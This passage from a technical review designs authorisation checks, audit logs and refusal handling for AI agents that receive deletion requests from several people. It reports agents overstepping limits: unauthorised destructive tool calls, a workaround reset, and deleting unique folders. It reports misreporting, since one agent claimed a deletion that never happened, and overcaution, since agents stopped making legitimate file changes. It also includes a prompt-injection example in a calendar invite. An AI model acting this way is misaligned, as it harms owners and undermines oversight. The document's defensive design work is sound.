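A further instruction required agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their memory or identity files. Averaged over four models, the share of malicious changes that the agents made fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. But the share of legitimate changes they made also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. The instruction made the models reluctant to change the files at all, but hardly any better at telling legitimate changes from malicious ones.

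### Destructive requests from non-owners

No published benchmark seems to measure how often agents carry out destructive requests from non-owners. The closest is *μ-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents that several people share. It counts tool calls that an agent makes in the wrong person's name, or that exceed what the speaker wanted or had authority to order. The four agents with tools made such calls in 21.8% to 71.8% of episodes. The tools accepted whatever name the agent gave for the requester without checking who was speaking.

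These errors are easy to miss because the task may still appear to succeed. The agent GPT-Realtime-2 completed 65.4% of its tasks by the ordinary measure, but only 52.5% without making an unauthorised call. The count of these errors includes misunderstandings as well as real breaches of authority, so it does not measure how often an agent obeyed someone it should have refused.

*AuthorityLens* (2026) includes 13 outcomes for file deletion and cleanup. In one, the agent must delete a folder and everything in it while keeping certain files elsewhere. The outcomes specify what the agent should delete and keep, but not who makes the request.

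For destructive requests from non-owners, the evidence therefore consists mainly of individual cases, such as those that Shapira and colleagues describe.

### Judgement inside the model or rules outside it

Researchers disagree about how much of this problem to leave to the model. Fan and colleagues argue that code should enforce who is authorised, what is restricted and whose instructions take precedence, because these are fixed while the system runs. It is also hard to separate instructions from data inside a model, which is another argument for checks outside it.

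The opposing argument is that rules outside the model cannot capture what a person meant. Zhang and colleagues point out that people give agents authority in ordinary language, which is ambiguous and depends on context, so an agent has to reason about the limits of its authority. They regard this reasoning as something to use as well as outside enforcement.

The results support outside checks because models apply even a short, explicit list of authorised people inconsistently, and some get worse as the conversation continues. Models' tendency to confuse instructions with data is a weaker reason, since ordinary pressure led agents to overstep more often than malicious text did, and the unauthorised users in Muses-Bench made their requests openly.

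However, outside checks would not have caught many of the failures in AuthorizationBench. Emily is allowed to delete her own mail, and her agent had access to it, so a check on her identity and permissions would have let the deletions through. A policy written for her task could have blocked them, but a person or model would first have had to infer from her words that she wanted only suggestions.

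Careful reviewers can disagree about such inferences. In one task, a user asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the performance dates from his show records, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human reviewer thought this exceeded the request, while the model acting as judge rated the additions as useful context. No access rule could have settled the question, because the answer depends on what the user meant. An agent cannot avoid interpreting requests, but an error rate of one in five on difficult tasks is too high when a mistake would be permanent.

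Enforcement can also fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists complaints from users of the coding assistant Claude Code. One complaint was that the software silently ignored rules denying access to certain files, and another was that destructive commands ran in a mode that was supposed to be read-only. Other complaints concern the model's judgement. Users said it repeatedly misread ambiguous feedback as an instruction to delete, and that it deleted a folder of unique files when asked to remove the folder only if it was empty. These are individual complaints, so they can't show which kind of failure is more common.

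The agent could have avoided deleting the folder by using `rmdir`, a standard command that removes a folder only if it is empty. The model would still have needed to understand the condition and choose that command, but the operating system would have enforced it. The agent instead used a command that deletes a folder along with its contents, so only the model could enforce the condition.

The same division works when requests come from several people. Code can look up whether the requester may order a deletion. If Chris writes "clear out the old mail", that check passes, and the result depends on how the model interprets "old". A limit on how many messages can be deleted and a trash folder he can restore them from would then protect him better than another identity check.

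## A decision procedure for deletion requests

Checks on identity, ownership, delegation and task limits each stop a different mistake, so an agent that receives deletion requests from several people needs all four. The procedure below puts them in order. It combines the ideas and systems discussed so far, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

### Deciding and blocking

Access control traditionally separates the component that decides whether an action is allowed from the component that blocks it. Surapani and colleagues use the standard names for these, policy decision point and policy enforcement point. Someone writes the rules in a third component, the policy administration point.

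The rules and the enforcement point can each fail while the other works. A rule that only Chris may remove the mail setup has no effect if the agent can run the reset through a shell that no enforcement point covers. Conversely, an enforcement point may check every call, but against rules that mention only the agent. Surapani and colleagues find roughly this arrangement in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed platform for running agents, where every call goes through a permission check that does not include the human the agent is acting for.

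The model should propose the call, not decide whether to allow it or enforce that decision. The decision point considers the proposal along with other facts. A well-trained model still helps because it proposes fewer calls that the enforcement point has to refuse.

### The procedure

```
when a message arrives:
  1. requester = the sender's account number, from the platform

for every tool call that would delete, remove or reset something:
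  2. targets = the exact objects the call would affect
  3. deciders = the people entitled to delete those targets
  4. if requester is not one of the deciders, and no valid
     delegation covers this requester, operation and targets:
         refuse, record, stop
  5. if the call exceeds the limits of the task:
         refuse, record, stop
  6. grade = "undoable" or "permanent" (if unknown, "permanent")
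  7. if grade is "permanent":
         ask a decider to approve this exact call
         if no valid approval arrives in time: refuse, record, stop
  8. repeat steps 2 to 5, then run the narrowest operation
     that fulfils the request
  9. check that the targets are gone and everything else remains
 10. record the request, the decision and the result
```

Steps 2 to 10 run for each tool call because an agent can change its method between calls, as Ash did when it came up with the reset.

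Some turns start without a message, such as when the agent works through a scheduled checklist. For these turns, the harness needs to have stored with the task who originally requested it. If it has no record of the requester, it should refuse any deletion.

| Step | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the sender | Harness | A name in the model's context is only text |
| 2. Resolve the resource | Model proposes, code resolves | Interpreting "the budget mail" takes language skills, but code can list what a call would reach |
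| 3. Find who has authority | Code | This is a lookup, so persistence and urgency cannot change the answer |
| 4. Check delegation | Code | A claim such as "Chris said I could" is not a stored delegation |
| 5. Check the task's limits | Code, using limits set beforehand | Text the agent reads later should not widen them |
| 6. Grade reversibility | Code, using a fixed list of operations | Ash was wrong about what the reset would do |
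| 7. Obtain approval | A person decides, and code chooses whom to ask | Ash asked Natalie |
| 8. Execute | Harness | It holds the credentials |
| 9. Verify | Code, by querying the service | Ash reported a deletion that had not happened |
| 10. Record | Code, in a log the agent cannot change | An agent with write access could alter the evidence |

The model can help explain a request for approval, but code should fill in the operation and the targets, and the approval should cover only that operation on those targets. The model also should not decide when to ask for approval, because models differ widely in how often they ask. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user before completing the task in 8.3% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 45.6%.

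Choosing the narrowest operation begins when the agent makes its plan. Zhou and Zhang point out that every permission in a plan may be necessary for that plan, even though another plan would need fewer. If Π(*g*) is the set of plans that achieve goal *g* well enough, *A*(π) the permissions that plan π requires and *G* the permissions currently granted, the agent should look for a plan π in Π(*g*) such that

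*A*(π) ⊆ *G*.

When Chris wants an email deleted, moving it to the trash satisfies this condition, but resetting the mail program does not. No plan satisfies the condition when Natalie wants the same email deleted, because in that case *G* contains no permission to delete anything in the mailbox.

The agent should then stop looking. A harness can discourage workarounds like Ash's by returning "this requester may not delete this message" instead of a general error. It should also apply the refusal to every tool, so a shell command aimed at the same message fails too.

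### Five requests

The table applies the procedure to Chris's mailbox under the sample mail policy, which allows the agent to move a few messages to the trash for the owner but forbids permanent deletion and changes to the mail program.

| Request | Deciding step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chris asks the agent to delete one email | 6: the trash makes it undoable | The agent moves the email to the trash without asking again |
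| Natalie asks for the same deletion | 4: she is not a decider and has no delegation | The agent refuses and offers to pass the request to Chris |
| Natalie asks for a reset of the mail setup | 4: she has no authority over the setup | The agent refuses, and step 5 would block the reset even for Chris |
| Dana, who has delegated rights over the "Newsletters" folder, asks the agent to empty it | 4: her delegation covers the messages in that folder | The agent moves those messages to the trash |
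| Someone with the display name "Chris" asks for a deletion from a new channel | 1: the account number is not Chris's | The agent treats the sender as a stranger and refuses |

This example assumes that Chris uses "delete" to mean "move to the trash". If he wants to erase the email permanently, the sample policy blocks the call at step 5 and he has to do it himself. An owner who finds this too strict could allow permanent deletion with approval, and the outcome would then depend on step 7.

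If a rule lets senders delete their own messages, Natalie could authorize deleting her email but not the mail setup. This is why step 2 comes before the search for someone with authority.

Dana's request takes the most preparation. Chris has to make an exception to the sample policy, which lets the agent trash mail only at his request and at most ten messages at a time. In step 2, the agent also has to find out what "empty" would include. For example, the folder might hold 340 newsletters and a subfolder of contracts. If Chris uses relationship-based rules like those of Ibrahim and Li, his administrator must decide whether Dana's rights extend to subfolders. If they do not, the agent should trash the newsletters, leave the contracts and tell Dana what it did.

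Chris might also withdraw Dana's delegation while the agent is working. Surapani and colleagues propose a similar test, in which a user authorises an hour of database queries and revokes the task after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 must fail, and the system must also handle any query already running when the user revokes the task. For Dana's folder, the harness could move the messages in small batches and repeat the checks before each batch.

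The sender of the last request could be Chris using a new account. If so, he can write from his registered account or change the register on the machine itself.

### A published trace of a refused call

Surapani and colleagues follow one refused action from the user's instruction to the audit record. The example is constructed, so it shows how a design should behave and is no evidence that a working system does. It runs as follows:

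1. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. The system grants permission to read that week's calendar and nothing else.
2. The assistant reads the calendar. One invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary information to go to an outside address, and the system labels the invitation's text as untrusted.
3. The model proposes a call to fetch the salary. The enforcement point refuses, because the personnel system is outside the task and the call derives from untrusted text.
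4. The model proposes an email to the outside address. The enforcement point refuses again, because the task includes no permission to send.
5. The enforcement point writes a record of the decision.
6. The user reviews the refusal and can approve the action once, narrow what the assistant may do, or confirm the refusal.

Neither refusal requires the system to recognise the hidden line as malicious. In the procedure above, both would happen at step 5.

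The result also depends on where the enforcement point is. A check inside the email tool can read the outside address but cannot detect that the idea of sending the email came from an invitation. A check at the email service finds a valid token. Only the harness, the software that runs the agent, has access to both the task and the source of the text. However, a call can bypass the harness, and only a check at the service is certain to catch it. This is a reason to combine a check in the harness with the restricted mail credential recommended for the sample policy.

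Two features of the trace need to change for deletion requests from non-owners. First, the person who gave the task also reviews the refusal. That is right for the calendar, which belongs to the user, but if Natalie had given the task, the system would let her approve the deletion. Only someone entitled to delete the targets should be able to approve it.

Second, the trace blocks untrusted text from influencing sensitive actions. A deletion nearly always depends on such text, because the agent has to read the mailbox to find the message, and anyone can send mail to it. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the agent from deleting a phishing email for Chris. Surapani and colleagues suggest requiring fresh authorisation for changes made after the agent reads untrusted content, so the agent would have to ask Chris to confirm his request. Asking seems unnecessary for a single message that he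 can restore from the trash, but he should see the list of messages before a large or permanent deletion.

### The audit record

The record should allow someone who was not present to work out what happened and why. For Natalie's first request, it might look like this:

`{"requester": "discord:4821", "request": "delete one email", "call": "trash_message", "target": "message 4471", "deciders": ["Chris"], "delegation": "none", "decision": "refused at step 4", "result": "not run"}`

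Surapani and colleagues would also log the time, the rule that matched, the state of any delegation when the call was made, what the tool returned and which sources influenced the request. The sources are the hardest to collect because a harness often cannot identify which passage led to a call.

The log has to be outside the agent's reach, and a hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each record *r*ᵢ gets a fingerprint that also covers the previous one:

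*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

If someone edits an old record, its fingerprint and all the later ones stop matching. A person with full control of the log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the owner should regularly copy the latest one to another system.

A deletion log can preserve the content the agent deleted, so it should record a message's number but not its text. The harness should also remove secrets from any request it stores. Even a message number and a date can be revealing, so access to the log needs its own rules.

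The record can show that Chris's account approved a call, and with a digital signature it can show that his key signed the approval, but it cannot prove that he understood what the call would do. Surapani and colleagues think more cryptography cannot solve this problem, which is a good reason to store exactly what the approval screen displayed.

Many organisations seem far from keeping such records. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the company Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They warn that surveys like this may reflect commercial interests.

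### How to refuse a non-owner

A refused requester needs to know that the agent will not act and who can reconsider the request. For Natalie, a suitable reply would be:

"I can't delete mail from this mailbox at your request. I can pass your request to the person who manages it, but they would see that it came from you. If you sent a password, changing it will protect you whether or not the email is deleted."

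In its reply, the agent gives her lack of permission as the reason for refusing, which reveals nothing about the mailbox. It also warns her before telling Chris about the request, because she may prefer to withdraw it.

The agent should give requesters without deletion rights the same reply whether or not the message exists. If it said "I can't find that email" to some requests and "you may not delete that email" to others, a stranger could find out who had written to the mailbox's owner. The harness can prevent this by refusing anyone who has no deletion rights in the mailbox before the agent searches for the message.

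Other helpful details can do harm. The agent should not explain that Chris is on holiday, give out his private address as Doug did with Andy's, or list alternative methods, which is how the reset came up. It should not pretend to have deleted the email either. If the requester keeps asking, the agent can repeat its reply without adding reasons, since each new reason gives the requester something to argue with.

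If Natalie thinks the refusal is a mistake, the agent can give her a reference number to quote to Chris, who can look up the record without her having to see it.

### What the procedure costs

The procedure will sometimes refuse legitimate requests. Dana may have taken over a mailbox before anyone updated the record, or a task limit may be too low for an ordinary clear-out. Surapani and colleagues note that studies almost always omit the rate of false refusals, although a system that refused everything would get a perfect score for stopping attacks. An owner can measure this rate by reviewing the refusals in the log each week and counting those he would have allowed.

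The automatic checks add little delay. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a detailed policy decision may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per check, checking Dana's 340 newsletters one at a time would take 34 seconds. A person can take hours or days to respond, so the procedure requires approval only when a deletion is permanent.

Even so, the owner may get so many approval requests that he starts approving them without reading. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover several calls that carry out the same decision. Chris could approve one list of messages instead of answering a prompt for each, as long as the agent cannot add to the list afterwards. Requests forwarded from non-owners add to the load, and a persistent person could use them to wear him down. The harness should limit how many each person can send and collect the rest in a daily summary.

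If the agent cannot reach the owner, it should leave the resource alone, because the owner can usually delete it later but may never recover it once it is gone. Waiting can still cause harm, for instance when a mailbox contains an exposed password or a legal deadline requires the erasure of someone's data. An owner who expects such cases should name a deputy in advance and record what the deputy may approve. The owner could also allow the agent to move a disputed message into a restricted folder, which limits who can read it and is easy to undo.

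If the owner takes a week to answer a request, the agent needs to run the procedure again when he does. The folder may contain new messages by then, and his approval would not cover them.

### Steps without a proven solution

Identifying an account on one platform, looking up an owner, limiting a credential and writing a log are ordinary programming tasks. Developers make mistakes in these tasks, as OpenClaw's advisories show, but know how to fix them. No published test seems to show a system reliably performing the following steps for deletion requests from several people.

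- **Identifying the requester behind another agent (step 1).** Surapani and colleagues compared three designs, including MCP with OAuth and Amazon Bedrock Agents. None of them carries the identity of the responsible human all the way to the service.
- **Finding everything a call would affect (step 2).** A tool may have effects that its description omits. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which list what a tool can read, send and change, but keeping these lists complete as tools change is an open problem.
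- **Setting the limits of a task (step 5).** Usually a model has to write them, as in Conseca and Progent. If it is the agent's own model, a manipulated request could produce the rules that permit it.
- **Obtaining an informed approval (step 7).** Software can check who approved a call, but how often to ask, and how to make people read the question, remains unsettled.
- **Verifying the result (step 9).** A service may time out without reporting whether it deleted anything. Software normally retries under the same identifier, so that the service can recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead split the request or switch tools, and the identifier then no longer matches.

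If a deletion times out, the harness should block further attempts on the same targets until the service confirms what happened, and the agent should tell the owner that the outcome is unknown.
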